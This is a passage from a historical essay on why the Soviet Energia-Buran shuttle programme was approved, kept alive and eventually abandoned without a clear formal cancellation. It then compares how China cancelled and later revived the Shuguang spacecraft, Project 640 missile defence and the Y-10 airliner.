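The study probably strengthened a decision that the leaders had already made. Siddiqi suggested as much to The Space Review, calling it the kind of report that senior Party officials could circulate to justify a commitment. Sikharulidze writes that the need for Energia-Buran was "confirmed" after Keldysh spoke to the Defence Council, the body under Brezhnev that decided on national security, which suggests that the decision had already been taken. In September 1978 a Central Committee official had Sikharulidze help write a page-and-a-half summary for Brezhnev. The institute also gained much work on the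 new programme, including calculating Buran's path through the atmosphere.

The order of events made Buran harder to stop. A critic could have discredited the study by asking how the bomb would get out of the cargo bay. But the leaders had already chosen a shuttle because the Americans were building one, and exposing the study's mistakes would not have changed their reason.

### Energia, Buran and the lessons of the N1

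Energia had a central stage with four engines that burned liquid hydrogen and oxygen. Four boosters surrounded it, each with one RD-170, an engine that burned kerosene and oxygen in four combustion chambers and produced 740 tonnes of thrust. Energia therefore needed eight engines at liftoff, whereas the N1's first stage had needed 30.

Buran was launched on the Energia rocket. The American orbiter carried its own main engines, so the shuttle could not fly without it. Glushko put all of the main engines on the rocket, so Energia could carry any load of up to about 100 tonnes, with or without an orbiter. This suited him because the leadership had not funded the giant rockets he proposed in 1974, but it needed something to launch a shuttle. Smithsonian magazine's *White Elephant* reports that his only real interest in Buran was that it was heavy enough to show what Energia could lift. To get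 his rocket, he accepted hydrogen fuel, which he had rejected for the N1.

Glushko also told the ministry and then the VPK that he must have a stand at the launch site where engineers could fire a complete, flight-ready Energia on the ground, a test that Korolev had not dared to ask for. Opponents called the stand an extravagance. They said that Energia's engines were reusable, so the factory could fire each one before installing it, and that Glushko only wanted the stand to hide how late the RD-170 was. They may have been partly right about his motives. Chertok credits Ustinov, by then minister of defence, with securing the decision in Glushko's favour. Builders made the stand strong enough to serve as a launch pad too.

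Work on the RD-170 engine began in 1976. Engineers first fired it in 1981, and it failed repeatedly. In June 1982 an engine exploded during a test of the first stage of Zenit, a smaller rocket that used nearly the same engine. The blast destroyed the industry's only stand for ground tests of heavy rockets. Mikhail Melnikov, an engine specialist at NPO Energia, compared the task with controlled nuclear fusion, which physicists had been promising for 25 years. Glushko insisted on continuing with the engine. After each failure his engineers had to find the cause, modify the engine and convince a commission drawn from several ministries. In December 1984 a series of tests succeeded completely.

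When an N1 engine blew up, it usually destroyed the whole rocket in front of a State Commission. Energia's RD-170 engines mostly blew up on test stands, where engineers could study the wreckage and try again. The extra testing made Energia a much better rocket than the N1. It also meant that the programme's opponents did not get the kind of launch failure that had given Ustinov the chance to halt the N1 in 1974.

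### Why nobody stopped it

Ustinov, who had ended the N1, protected Buran for almost nine years. He helped bring about the decree of February 1976, and on 8 November, as the new minister of defence, he approved the technical requirements that the decree had told the ministry to write. Buran's patron was now in charge of its customer, an advantage over the N1, whose customer had disliked and underfunded it. Ustinov died in December 1984, the month in which the engine tests succeeded. If he had died two years earlier, when the test stand was in ruins, Buran might have been in danger, although the sources mention no senior official who was ready to move against it then.

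The number of organisations involved made such a move less likely. In 1976 the aviation ministry created a new enterprise, NPO Molniya, to build the orbiter's airframe, and merged several older design bureaus into it. According to Smithsonian magazine, ministries fought one another for parts of the project, which at its peak employed more than 150,000 people at over 50 factories. An interdepartmental council met regularly, usually at the launch site, to take the main technical and organisational decisions. Its members were the ministries involved, all the chief designers, the heads of the main factories and three representatives of the Academy of Sciences. Almost all of them had something to lose if the programme ended, and the council was not responsible for deciding whether to cancel it.

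The programme also took precedence over plans for a lunar expedition. In 1977 Bushuyev, who was designing the expedition under Glushko, complained to Chertok that nobody except Glushko was interested in it, because the ministry and the VPK wanted to catch up with the American shuttle. In 1978 an expert commission under Keldysh rejected the lunar plans and found that they distracted NPO Energia from its main task, the new reusable system.

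The end of Apollo had weakened the case for the N1, but the American shuttle's first flight in April 1981, more than seven years before Buran's, strengthened the case for continuing Buran. Sikharulidze points to American nuclear directives of 1980 and 1982 as further grounds for alarm. The goal of parity with the United States also came with no deadline. In August 1985 the government ordered flight tests of the orbiter to begin in the last quarter of 1986. Buran flew almost two years behind that schedule, but the delay did not put the programme in doubt.

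Because Buran's purpose was to match the US Space Shuttle, the programme had little need of cargo. From the start, nobody was sure what Buran would be used for, according to RussianSpaceWeb. The proposed uses were mostly hypothetical military tasks and the assembly of a future space station, Mir-2. Igor Volk, who led the Buran test pilots, said that no design bureau was developing satellites to fit its cargo bay. Molniya still built eight full-size test models, and Popular Science's *Why the Soviet space shuttle was left to rot* counts four orbiters in various stages of completion at the end of the programme.

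Stepan Mikoyan, who directed Molniya's flight tests, told Smithsonian magazine that even afterwards no one could say exactly what the program had cost. He said the Central Committee would decide on something like Buran and "then just throw rubles at it until it was done". This is a very clear example of what Kornai called a soft budget constraint, though Mikoyan was speaking loosely and long after the event.

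The estimates for a single launch are more definite. RussianSpaceWeb puts the price of delivering about 20 tonnes on Energia-Buran at 270 million roubles, against 5.5 million for a similar load on a Proton, which makes Buran about 49 times as expensive. At that price, 15 flights would have cost as much as the state spent on the N1 programme before stopping it. Vitaly Zhilo, the officer who oversaw construction of Buran's runway, remembered a smaller gap and thought the rockets used for Progress cargo ships could do the job for a tenth of the money.

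The sources don't explain how the estimate was made, and the cost per flight of a reusable vehicle depends heavily on how many flights share its fixed costs. Even at the lower ratio, Buran would have been too expensive for launching ordinary satellites. Its one advantage over a Proton was that it could bring 20 tonnes back from orbit, but the Soviet Union had nothing of that size it wanted to bring back.

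### Doubters and defenders

Many people inside the programme doubted Buran, and Lewis says that Soviet space scientists roundly condemned the decision. But most of the surviving complaints come from interviews given after Buran had failed, when it was easy to claim to have been a sceptic. Gleb Lozino-Lozinsky's objection is better evidence, because it dates from the spring of 1976 and the man he was arguing with recorded it.

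Lozino-Lozinsky had designed a small spaceplane called Spiral in the 1960s and had just become head of Molniya. When Okhotsimsky, Sikharulidze and a colleague presented their study to him, he raised his voice and told them that their idea of the shuttle's military use was nonsense. They argued for an hour. Then, according to Sikharulidze, Lozino-Lozinsky suddenly proposed that they stop arguing and cooperate. He did not believe in the threat that justified the project, but this did not stop him from leading the work on the orbiter.

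The test pilots were the harshest critics. Volk said that "hypocrites and fools from a dozen ministries" ran the programme. He had a grievance. He had flown more than half of the 24 atmospheric test flights of a jet-powered Buran prototype, while engineers gradually handed the controls to a computer until the last few landings needed no pilot. Another pilot, Zabolotsky, spoke so openly at home about his distrust of the bosses that his daughter turned down a place as a cosmonaut.

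Volk also said that at a party in 1988 a drunken superior told him, "It would be great if we had an accident on the orbital flight." An accident would have given officials a plausible reason to cancel. The only source for this is Volk, and the man may have been joking. But the story suggests that Buran lasted partly because, as with the N1, officials who privately wanted a way out would not propose one before the rocket had failed.

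Others defended Buran. Alexander Bashilov, who later ran Molniya, said that the Soviet Union had had no choice but to respond to the American shuttle, which might carry nuclear weapons or steal satellites. Chertok defended the programme on technical grounds and considered Energia-Buran as good as the shuttle. He was proudest of the Energia rocket, which could have launched large cargoes other than Buran. Yet he also believed that the money would have been better spent on a Moon base, and that it would have been more than enough to build one.

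### The flights of 1987 and 1988

Energia first flew on 15 May 1987, without Buran, from the test stand that Glushko had fought for. It carried Polyus, a prototype military laser station. Mozzhorin's institute had once suspected the Americans of planning to test such weapons with their shuttle. The rocket worked. Polyus was supposed to fire its own engine to reach orbit, but a fault in its control system pointed it the wrong way, and the engine drove it into the ocean.

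Buran took another eighteen months. By the summer of 1988 the hardware was ready but the software was not. Five organisations had each written part of the program for the orbiter's descent and landing. Sikharulidze's colleagues checked the descent code by eye and found two serious errors in every thousand instructions. Glushko, then 79, was still asking Chertok and others why programming was so difficult. He fell ill in his office before the launch and did not attend it.

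The first attempt, on 29 October, stopped 51 seconds before lift-off, when the automatic launch system detected a fault. On 15 November a storm front was moving in from the Aral Sea, but officials decided to go ahead. Energia lifted off at six in the morning, Moscow time, carrying Buran with nobody aboard. Soviet rules required two successful uncrewed flights before anyone could fly in a new spacecraft.

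Buran orbited the Earth twice, then descended through cloud and a strong crosswind to land at Baikonur 206 minutes after launch. At the last moment its computer chose an unexpected approach, and the pilot of the escorting fighter had to swerve out of its way. The engineers later estimated the probability of that choice at three or four per cent. Buran landed within a metre and a half of the runway's centre line. Sergei Krikalev, a cosmonaut and champion aerobatic pilot, thought it looked as though a good pilot was flying. Zabolotsky gave the landing four out of ten because he thought no sensible pilot would have flown that approach.

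Zhilo had worked on the runway for eight years. He recalled that after the landing, he and his colleagues knew they had shown it could be done and that the money would now run out.

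## How Buran ended, 1989–1993

The money that Zhilo expected to run out lasted a few more years. Within hours of Buran's landing, the Central Committee congratulated the team on opening a new stage in Soviet space research. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Party leader, praised the flight as proof that the country could solve any problem. Glushko died in January 1989, and Yuri Semenov succeeded him as head of NPO Energia.

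More flights were already scheduled. Spacefacts' *Cancelled Spaceflights* lists a second uncrewed flight for Buran in 1989, followed by an orbital flight with Igor Volk and Magomed Tolboyev aboard. Chladek's *A Brief History of Soviet Space Shuttle Buran, Part Two* describes a plan for the second orbiter, nicknamed Ptichka ("little bird"), to carry a crew and an X-ray telescope to the Mir space station. Mir had one docking port for the orbiter and another for the telescope.

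### The Defence Council's compromise

On 6 May 1989 the Defence Council, chaired by Gorbachev, discussed Buran. According to The Gipster's *The life and death of Buran* (2013), a blog post, the programme's managers wanted five orbiters, which would start carrying crews to a new station, Mir-2, in 1992. The Council disliked the plan and told the managers to cut the programme back and quickly work out what missions Buran would fly, but it approved the work through 2000.

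Thirteen years after the decree that created Buran, the Council had identified its main weakness, the lack of a clear purpose. It responded by paying for a smaller programme and asking what Buran could be used for. This avoided a write-off and kept the factories working. It was also hard to argue for scrapping an orbiter that had just flown almost perfectly.

The programme was slowing down two years before the Soviet Union broke up, though from the outside little seemed to have changed. A week after the meeting, the An-225, a giant aircraft designed to transport the orbiter, carried Buran for the first time, and it took Buran to the Paris air show that summer. By Chladek's account, another orbiter and an Energia rocket stood on the launch pad for tests about a year later. But the second flight did not happen in 1989, and RussianSpaceWeb records that engineers did their last practical work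 with the jet-powered prototype on 28 December of that year.

### Space spending in the newspapers

By then glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of more open public debate, had loosened censorship, and Soviet citizens could read about what space flight cost. Christopher Klein, writing for the History channel, describes unusually harsh criticism of the space budget. Buran's critics, some of them inside the space programme, repeated the old complaints about its cost and lack of cargo. They also said it took too long to prepare, could launch in only a few directions and would respond too slowly to be useful as a weapon.

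In an article on Astronautix, a visitor to Moscow in early 1989 forecast that a public backlash would lead to Buran's cancellation. The visitor named Boris Yeltsin as a politician strongly opposed to space spending. Yeltsin won a seat in the new Soviet parliament that March and became president of Russia in 1991.

The criticism spread beyond Buran. JPRS's *Science & Technology USSR* (1991), a collection of Soviet press reports translated by the American government, lists a commentator's call for cuts to the space programme, an article describing Mir as a technical and economic failure, and a complaint that a joint flight with Britain had cost far more than it earned. Afanasyev, who had been the rocket minister when the N1 ended, defended the programme in an interview. In June 1991 the cosmonauts from the British flight held a news conference, but no Soviet or British journalists came. One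 of the cosmonauts, Viktor Afanasyev, said that space "has to be profitable". A month later Moscow radio reported that officials had cancelled a Soyuz flight for economic reasons.

These reports show how much harder it had become to defend Buran. If Mir was judged by its earnings after five years in orbit, an orbiter without cargo had little chance. The N1's leaders had never faced such questions, because the rocket was secret. But press criticism alone did not stop Buran. The Defence Council extended the programme while the criticism was under way, and Mir survived the same debate.

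### The customer, the Party and the ministry

The Ministry of Defence had written Buran's requirements when Ustinov was minister. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the ministry fully realised after the 1988 flight that the system had no purpose that could justify its cost. The journalist Valeriy Ageyev wrote in a Moscow newspaper in April 1993 that the military "had no proposals for its use" and that Buran had become an unexpected gift (JPRS, *Science & Technology Central Eurasia*, 1993). Neither account gives the date the military lost interest, and the officers may simply have felt free to say what Komissarov had told the August 1974 review, that they did not need to launch 30-tonne loads.

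Semenov weakened his own case for Buran in a 1991 television interview, when he admitted that the military had developed it to counter the American shuttle. The Cold War was ending by then, so his admission left the programme with little reason to continue.

In August 1991 a group of senior officials tried to seize power from Gorbachev and failed. One of them was Oleg Baklanov, who had run the Ministry of General Machine Building from 1983 to 1988, while it built Energia and Buran. He then became the Central Committee secretary for the defence industry, the post Ustinov had held when the N1 ended. Baklanov went to prison, and Buran lost its last powerful protector. On 23 August, two days after the coup collapsed, Moscow television reported that space workers were worried about the programme's future. In November Yeltsin banned the Party in Russia, so the Central Committee post from which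 officials had protected rocket programmes no longer existed.

The Ministry of General Machine Building disappeared with the Soviet Union at the end of 1991. Its enterprises passed to a Russian industry ministry, but several design bureaus, including NPO Energia, refused to cooperate with the new arrangement. Yeltsin founded the Russian Space Agency in early 1992, and its plans did not include Energia-Buran.

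In an interview that JPRS translated in June 1993, Yuri Koptev, the agency's first director, said that officials and members of parliament had been asking whether Russia should have a space programme at all. By his account, the agency had requested as much money for 1992 as in 1991 but received less, and inflation consumed nearly 30 per cent of what it received. It still launched 25 civilian spacecraft and carried out about 80 per cent of its planned work on crewed flight, falling behind mainly on long-range projects.

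Koptev also said that the draft 1993 budget would more than double the agency's funding after inflation. He was defending his agency, and a draft budget doesn't guarantee payment, so the actual increase may have been smaller. Still, with more money in prospect, he planned communications satellites and a new station. A newspaper headline in February 1993 called Mir-2 the "key project" of the new Russian space programme.

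### Was Buran ever formally cancelled?

In April 1993, people who worked on Buran did not describe it as cancelled. Mikhail Osin, a senior figure at the orbiter's builder, Molniya, told a newspaper on 3 April that the second launch "keeps getting moved". He added that the Tushino plant, which assembled the orbiters, had thrown out the lathes that made the heat-resistant tiles. Each orbiter needed 40,000 tiles. Ten days later Ageyev wrote that Buran was in mothballs and that its crewed flights were "in doubt".

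In May the Council of Chief Designers stated that, despite the success of Energia-Buran, the government could not ensure that work on it would continue. According to The Gipster's account, this was the nearest the programme came to a formal cancellation. RussianSpaceWeb reports that Semenov publicly admitted in 1993 that the project was dead.

National Geographic and Klein, by contrast, report that Russia officially cancelled Buran in 1993, and The Moscow Times (2014) uses the word "formally". The most precise account is that President Yeltsin ended the programme on 30 June 1993 to save money. It appears in *Buran grounded* (1993), an online almanac page filed under that date, and in PrivacyTools wiki's *Buran programme*, a copy of an old Wikipedia article. The almanac names no source and the Wikipedia article cites only an Astronautix entry, so the date may rest on that entry alone.

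None of these accounts quotes or numbers a decree ending Buran, although RussianSpaceWeb identifies the decree that started the programme as No. 132-51. Popular Science, which lists the history by Hendrickx and Vis among its sources, states that nobody ever formally cancelled Buran. In an earlier work, *The Origins and Evolution to the Energiya Rocket Family*, Hendrickx (2002) writes that budget realities led to the programme's cancellation in the early 1990s, but he may mean only that the money stopped. www1.ru (2025) gives no single date and places the end over 1990–1993.

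The evidence indicates that the Russian state stopped funding Buran in 1992 or 1993 and left it out of the new space programme, which the chief designers acknowledged in May 1993. Yeltsin may have signed an unpublished order cancelling Buran that June, but without a text or an order number, the case for this is weak. Even if he did, the programme had already ended by then.

It is also unclear who would have needed such an order. By 1993 the two bodies that issued joint decrees, the Central Committee and the Soviet Council of Ministers, had ceased to exist, and neither Semenov nor the Council of Chief Designers had the authority to act in their place. After Glushko stopped the N1, the higher offices still existed and could write it off, but Buran's creators had nobody above them to complete the formal cancellation.

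buran.fr, a website about the programme, offers a more human explanation. It reports that by 1993 there was not even enough money to close the project, and that nobody had the courage to do so because it would have meant admitting that the years of work were for nothing. The site doesn't say who told it this. It is easy to believe, however, because Chertok described the same reluctance among the officials who put off writing off the N1.

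### Separating the causes

Mir, the Soyuz spacecraft and the Proton rocket survived the same economic collapse, hostile newspapers, and loss of the Party and the ministry, so these troubles can't fully explain why Buran ended. Unlike them, Buran had no regular work and was very expensive. Estimates of its total cost run from Osin's 12 billion roubles to the 20 billion in the old Wikipedia article.

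Buran had lacked a use since 1976, and the Defence Council recognised this in 1989, when the state could still pay for the programme. The search for missions produced little. Buran had been meant to match a military threat, but Osin recalled that officials required every launch to make a profit, and that engineers calculated they might manage this by producing insulin, interferon and crystals in orbit.

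The economic collapse explains when Buran ended better than it explains why Buran was cut. The collapse forced the new agency to decide what to keep, and the agency kept the spacecraft that were already in use. It also made Buran harder to revive later. Koptev said that 30,000 engineers and 40,000 workers left the industry in 1992. Osin said that a third of Molniya's staff had gone and that an engineer there earned 9,000 roubles a month, at a time when a private firm had offered a young woman the interviewer knew a starting salary of 50,000.

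The end of the Cold War removed the leaders' stated reason for building Buran. The American shuttle was still flying, so cancelling Buran would reopen the gap it was meant to close. But the US Air Force had given up its plan to launch shuttles from Vandenberg after the Challenger accident of 1986, and those were the flights that had alarmed Okhotsimsky and Sikharulidze. Leaders in Moscow also no longer felt they needed an equivalent of every American system.

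Losing its patrons hurt the programme mostly because it had no other support. The first flight went ahead despite Ustinov's death in 1984, and the 1989 compromise came after both he and Glushko had died. Baklanov's arrest could have done more damage, since it came just as the state was deciding what to save. But the ministry and the Party were about to disappear, so he could probably have done little for Buran in 1992 even without the arrest.

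The breakup of the Soviet Union was a separate obstacle. The launch site was now in Kazakhstan, and Koptev said that Russia had lost a year reaching a general agreement on it. The factory that built Energia's boosters was in Ukraine. In The Moscow Times' *Factory Junks Buran Shuttles*, an official says that nobody could reopen the project because it had involved several thousand factories across the Soviet Union. Skorodelov (2018), in *Lessons from «Buran»*, puts the number at several hundred. His figure is probably closer, since he was a deputy chief designer at Molniya, but even several hundred factories would have been very difficult to bring back together across new borders.

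### If the Soviet Union had survived

There is a good case that Buran would have continued. The Defence Council had approved it through 2000, and the joint decree of 1976 was still in force. By 1993 the second orbiter needed only a few more electronic units. Energia might also have been useful, because the designers of Mir-2 could use it to launch modules about as capable as the whole of Mir. The Soviet state rarely closed a large programme while its ministry, factories and patrons were in place.

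One argument against blaming the Soviet collapse for Buran's end is that the programme had stalled before it. The Soviet Union had more than three years after November 1988 to launch Buran again, with a rocket that had worked twice, but never did. The Defence Council had already cut the programme and asked for missions for it, but no convincing ones had appeared. By 1991 officials were cancelling even Soyuz flights to save money.

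What would have happened to Buran if the Soviet Union had survived depends partly on what kind of state it became. One that kept Gorbachev's reforms, with a critical press, a parliament and shrinking defence budgets, would probably have let the programme wind down after one or two more flights. One that returned to Brezhnev's habits might have flown Buran occasionally for many years, since parity with the American shuttle had been reason enough before. Outright cancellation seems unlikely in either case, because leaders could more easily cut the programme's funding without formally ending it, as they had already done in 1989. The collapse of the state probably sped up the programme's decline.

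Energia had a better chance of surviving than Buran. In 1993 a Russian newspaper listed the rocket's launch price at 80 to 100 million dollars for 100 tonnes, against 40 to 60 million for the 21 tonnes a Proton could lift. At most prices in those ranges, Energia was less than half as expensive per tonne, although nobody ever bought a launch at that price. American and Russian specialists discussed using it to build Freedom, NASA's planned space station, and another newspaper estimated that this could earn Russia two or three billion dollars. But NASA's partners would have had to redesign the modules to fit the rocket. Instead, the two countries merged Freedom and Mir-2 into the International Space Station, and Energia never flew again.

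### What was lost and what survived

The factories had five orbiters finished or under construction when the money stopped.

| Orbiter | State when work stopped | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Buran | Flown once | Destroyed at Baikonur in 2002 |
| Ptichka | Almost complete | Still in a building at Baikonur in 2021, when vandals covered it with graffiti |
| Third | Under construction | Stood partly dismantled at the Tushino plant for years |
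| Fourth | Early construction | Taken apart, with some pieces later sold online |
| Fifth | Just begun | Dismantled and destroyed |

The orbiter Buran ended up on top of an Energia rocket in the Baikonur building where workers had once assembled the N1, and visitors could see it there. Nobody maintained the building properly, and on 12 May 2002 its roof collapsed, destroying the orbiter and the rocket. The Gipster reports that the collapse killed seven workers.

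Osin said in a 1993 interview that Molniya wanted to build a model of Buran from scrapped compartments and open a restaurant inside it for foreigners. Molniya assembled an orbiter from leftover parts that year, and it became a tourist attraction in Moscow's Gorky Park.

The rocket's engines fared much better. Hendrickx and Vis count Zenit, which used nearly the same engine as Energia's boosters, among the programme's lasting results, along with Sea Launch, a company that launched Zenits from a floating platform. They also list two smaller relatives of the four-chamber RD-170: the two-chamber RD-180, which powered American Atlas rockets, and the single-chamber RD-191, which powers Russia's Angara. By February 1993 Energomash, Glushko's old engine bureau, had a marketing deal with the American manufacturer Pratt & Whitney. Glushko's insistence on finishing the engine after the 1982 explosion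 had therefore proved worthwhile, though not for the shuttle he built it to launch.

As in 1974, how each team fared depended on whether it had other work. NPO Energia ran Mir and built Soyuz, so it could move people to jobs that foreign partners would pay for. The Tushino plant had no such business. It tried making disposable syringes, but the market soon had too many. It then tried bullet-proof vests, which nobody would buy, and later made buses and diapers. Other workers used the leftover tile material to make housings for baking porcelain teeth.

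Molniya's engineers took whatever contracts they could find, including a system for identifying people by the shape of their skulls and design work on a new Moskvich car. Lozino-Lozinsky, who had argued against the shuttle in 1976 before agreeing to build it, wanted to return to something like his original idea. He proposed a successor to Buran called MAKS, a small reusable spaceplane that would take off from the back of the An-225. Molniya promoted it for years but never found an investor.

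## Three state technology programmes that China cancelled

Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, China's Communist Party also cancelled three large technology programmes: the Shuguang crewed spacecraft, the Project 640 missile-defence effort, and the Y-10 airliner. The Chinese state survived and grew much richer, so its leaders could later change their minds, whereas Russia's leaders could hardly afford to revive the N1 or Buran.

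Chinese records reveal less than Soviet ones. Kulacki and Lewis (2009), in *A Place for One's Mat*, drew on Chinese-language histories and interviews with senior figures in the space programme. They caution that political authorities vet those histories, which probably leaves them incomplete. They also warn against inferring China's behaviour or motives from Soviet history, because the differences between the two countries' traditions outweigh the similarities between their institutions. Orders, budgets and dates are easier to compare between the two countries than motives are.

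### Shuguang, the first astronaut programme

China's defence science commission, which managed strategic weapons, held a secret meeting on crewed spaceflight in March 1966. By January 1968 engineers in the missile ministry had a draft proposal and a name, Shuguang, meaning "dawn". In the spring of 1970 about 400 specialists met in Beijing to discuss it. China launched its first satellite on 24 April, and after an enthusiastic speech by Qian Xuesen, the American-trained scientist behind the missile programme, the specialists proposed putting an astronaut in space by the end of 1973. Mao Zedong, Premier Zhou Enlai and the defence minister, Lin Biao, approved the plan on 14 July, and it was named Project 714 after the date.

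The designers modelled Shuguang on the American Gemini capsule. According to Xinmin Weekly (2021), it would have carried two people and weighed more than three tonnes. It was to fly without a crew in 1973 and with one in 1974. The air force chose about twenty astronauts from nearly 2,000 pilots, who began a two-year training course in May 1971.

Lin Biao, Mao's designated successor, died on 13 September 1971 when his plane crashed in Mongolia on its way to the Soviet Union. The government said he had plotted to kill Mao. Lin had close ties to the air force, which was supplying the astronauts. Shortly afterwards Mao disbanded the astronaut corps, saying, "We should take care of affairs here on earth first".

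Fang Guojun, the top-ranked candidate, told China Daily that Mao had ordered the group to keep the programme secret even from their families, and that his wife and three sons never suspected anything (Li and Peng 2009, *Stellar pioneer*). The pilots had been told that they might be called back, so Fang kept his weight at 78 kilograms for three decades. He also remembered the spacecraft as complete, but he may have seen a mock-up, because Mao had approved the project only a year earlier and its managers could hardly find any money.

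Yang Guoning, a deputy head of the missile ministry, recalled first seeking that money from the Special Committee, a small body under Zhou that oversaw strategic weapons. Zhou told him in exasperation that he was moving money from one pocket to another, and sent him to Yu Qiuli, the head of state planning. Yu asked for a report, held a meeting and sent him back to Zhou. Yang then gave up. He said that the country was broke and that even Qian did not dare to plead with Zhou for funds.

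Shuguang also lost money to other spacecraft, according to Liu and Wan's *Exploring Manned Aerospace Engineering of PRC*, an article in a Taiwanese defence journal. It blames the programme's shortage of money on satellites that China was developing at the same time for communications, navigation and photography from recoverable capsules. Those satellites had practical uses, and the recoverable ones survived the upheaval. China launched nine successfully between 1975 and 1987.

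Lin's fall probably prompted Mao to act when he did, but nobody rescued the project afterwards because China was too poor. If the air force had been the only problem, Mao could have given the work to another service. *China's space development history* (Erickson, 2014) attributes the failure of the early crewed efforts to a lack of funding and priority.

Accounts of when Shuguang ended differ by seven years. China Daily's timeline gives 1971, and Liu and Wan give 1972. Kulacki and Lewis found one Chinese history that gives 1975, without details, and others in which Deng Xiaoping, by then the country's effective leader, formally cancelled the project in August 1978. He had received a grim progress report from its directors and decided that China should stay out of the space race and concentrate on useful satellites.

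These dates mostly mark different steps. Mao's words ended the astronauts' training, but the project continued on a tiny budget, and by 1978 there was little left for Deng to cancel. Qian had written to the head of the space-medicine institute in January 1977 and again in March 1978, asking for support for a crash programme to put a person in space by 1985, which suggests that the old programme was no longer working.

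Those letters are the clearest sign of resistance, and they had no effect. The pilots eventually returned to their squadrons. The space-medicine institute had to leave its premises at a Beijing university and was nearly abolished. Spacecraft designers fared better because the recoverable satellites let them keep developing capsules that could survive re-entry.

### Project 640, a shield against missiles

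Mao personally asked for missile defence. Liu Bingfeng (2018), in *640工程* ("Project 640"), traces the idea to Mao's 1957 visit to Moscow, where he watched films of Soviet nuclear weapons and remarked that wherever there is a spear there will be a shield. Early in 1964 he told Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the defence science commission, to assign people to work only on missile defence. Mao said it would not matter if they failed, or if they succeeded and nobody ever used the result, since the Great Wall had not been much use either.

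In March 1964 a conference under Qian divided the work among interceptor missiles, a giant gun and lasers. In 1966 the commission added early-warning radars and the study of how warheads behave as they re-enter the atmosphere. Engineers got as far as a long-range tracking radar and an interceptor called Fanji-1 ("Counterattack 1"), meant to destroy a missile with flying fragments. After the border clashes with the Soviet Union in 1969, Zhou approved converting a whole academy of the missile ministry to missile and satellite defence.

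The project then declined for several reasons. Relations with the United States improved in the 1970s. The Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed class enemies, removed many of the project's leading scientists, according to *ASAT program of China*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. Mao died in 1976. The same article reports that in 1978 Deng ordered that resources be concentrated on intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles, which could threaten an enemy but not stop its warheads.

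Liu Bingfeng records that Deng, then a vice-premier, ordered an end to Project 640 on 19 March 1980, and that the space ministry formally closed it at a meeting in 1982. MacDonald and Ferguson instead say in *Chinese Strategic Missile Defense* (2015) that Deng cancelled it in 1983. Liu Bingfeng's dates are more convincing because he gives the exact day of Deng's order and records the ministry's closure separately.

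He also lists the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, among the changes that weakened the case for the project. China did not sign the treaty, and it did not limit the missiles that either superpower could fire at China. It may still have made missile defence seem less urgent, but his other reasons, cost and technical difficulty, are stronger. MacDonald and Ferguson add that Deng put economic development first.

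Liu Bingfeng gives no cost for the project and mentions no protests. He reports that the ministry kept two lines of research, on how lasers damage their targets and on the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions. That left a small group of specialists working on part of the problem.

### The Y-10 airliner

Engineers in Shanghai began work in August 1970 on the Y-10, a four-engined jet that could seat up to 178 passengers. They used the Boeing 707 as their reference. The Chinese engine they had planned to use was not ready, so they fitted American ones that the state airline had bought as spares for its 707s. The aircraft first flew on 26 September 1980 and, according to AirlineReporter (2013), made 130 flights in all.

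Only one Y-10 flew, according to Key.Aero's *Airliner history Shanghai Y-10*. Counts of two or three probably include airframes built for ground tests.

The end of the Y-10 is harder to attribute to one person than the end of Project 640. SHINE's *China aviation history* dates it to 1985 and attributes it to technical problems that China could not solve without foreign expertise. AirlineGeeks' *Built to Fail* (2017) emphasizes the design's age and politics. The 707 was a 1950s design, and the Y-10 would have had to compete with the far superior Boeing 767. In 1984, critics were still calling the Y-10 a symbol of Maoism and urging Chinese companies to embrace Airbus and Boeing.

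The political charge had some basis. The Y-10 dated from the Cultural Revolution and came from Shanghai, the power base of the Gang of Four, the radicals around Mao's wife whom other leaders arrested in 1976. Erickson contrasts aviation with missiles and satellites, which senior figures such as Zhou and Nie protected through the upheavals. Aviation had no comparable protectors. But even a well-protected Y-10 would have had trouble finding buyers, since airlines could choose newer aircraft.

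Officials also had a replacement programme. AirlineGeeks reports that before the cancellation, the Shanghai company had begun looking into making parts for the American manufacturer McDonnell Douglas, and the two signed a deal in 1985. The Y-10's weaknesses were reason enough to drop it, though this timeline allows the possibility that officials gave it up to get the American contract. AirlineReporter, however, places the approach to McDonnell Douglas shortly after the Y-10's withdrawal.

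The deal gave the factory's staff work building McDonnell Douglas airliners in what would have been the Y-10 plant. The first flew in 1987, and they completed 35, according to *MD-90 Trunkliner*. Shanghai was then due to build 20 of a newer model, the MD-90. But China had replaced its own airliner with one that an American company could discontinue, and Boeing ended the MD-90 after taking over McDonnell Douglas. In August 1998 the Chinese side asked to cancel its part of the programme, Jeziorski reported for Flightglobal. A vice-president of the Shanghai company told reporters that more than 6,000 production workers were involved.

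### What came back, and why

All three goals returned, though none of the original designs did.

| Programme | When work stopped | Return of the goal | First results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuguang | Astronaut corps disbanded after September 1971; formal end in 1978 | Research plan in 1986; approval in 1992 | First Chinese astronaut in orbit, 2003 |
| Project 640 | Deng's order in 1980; formal end in 1982 | Research from 1986; interceptor projects after 2005 | Interception tests in 2010 and 2013 |
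| Y-10 | 1985 | New state aircraft company in 2008 | C919 first flew in 2017 and entered service in 2023 |

China revived crewed flight and missile defence in response to the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, partly from space. After President Ronald Reagan announced the plan in March 1983, Chinese officials argued for three years about whether to start a high-technology programme of their own or wait until the economy was stronger.

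On 3 March 1986 four senior scientists bypassed the bureaucracy and sent a proposal directly to Deng Xiaoping. One of them, Wang Daheng, asked a former office mate who had married Deng's daughter to deliver it. Two days later Deng wrote that the matter was very important and told the premier not to delay. That autumn the leadership approved 10 billion yuan for what became the 863 Program. This was about half of that year's defence budget and a thousand times the 10 million yuan that Wang Ganchang, another of the four, had suggested.

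The programme funded new research on missile defence, but progress was uneven. MacDonald and Ferguson say that Chinese interest waned after the Soviet collapse in 1991. Roberts's *China and Ballistic Missile Defense* (2003) dates an expansion of the work to between 1992 and 1998. According to Huanqiu's *红旗19导弹曝光揭开中国反导防御系统神秘面纱* (2014), a feature on a newer interceptor, China merely followed American technology in the late 1990s and approved several interceptors of its own after 2005.

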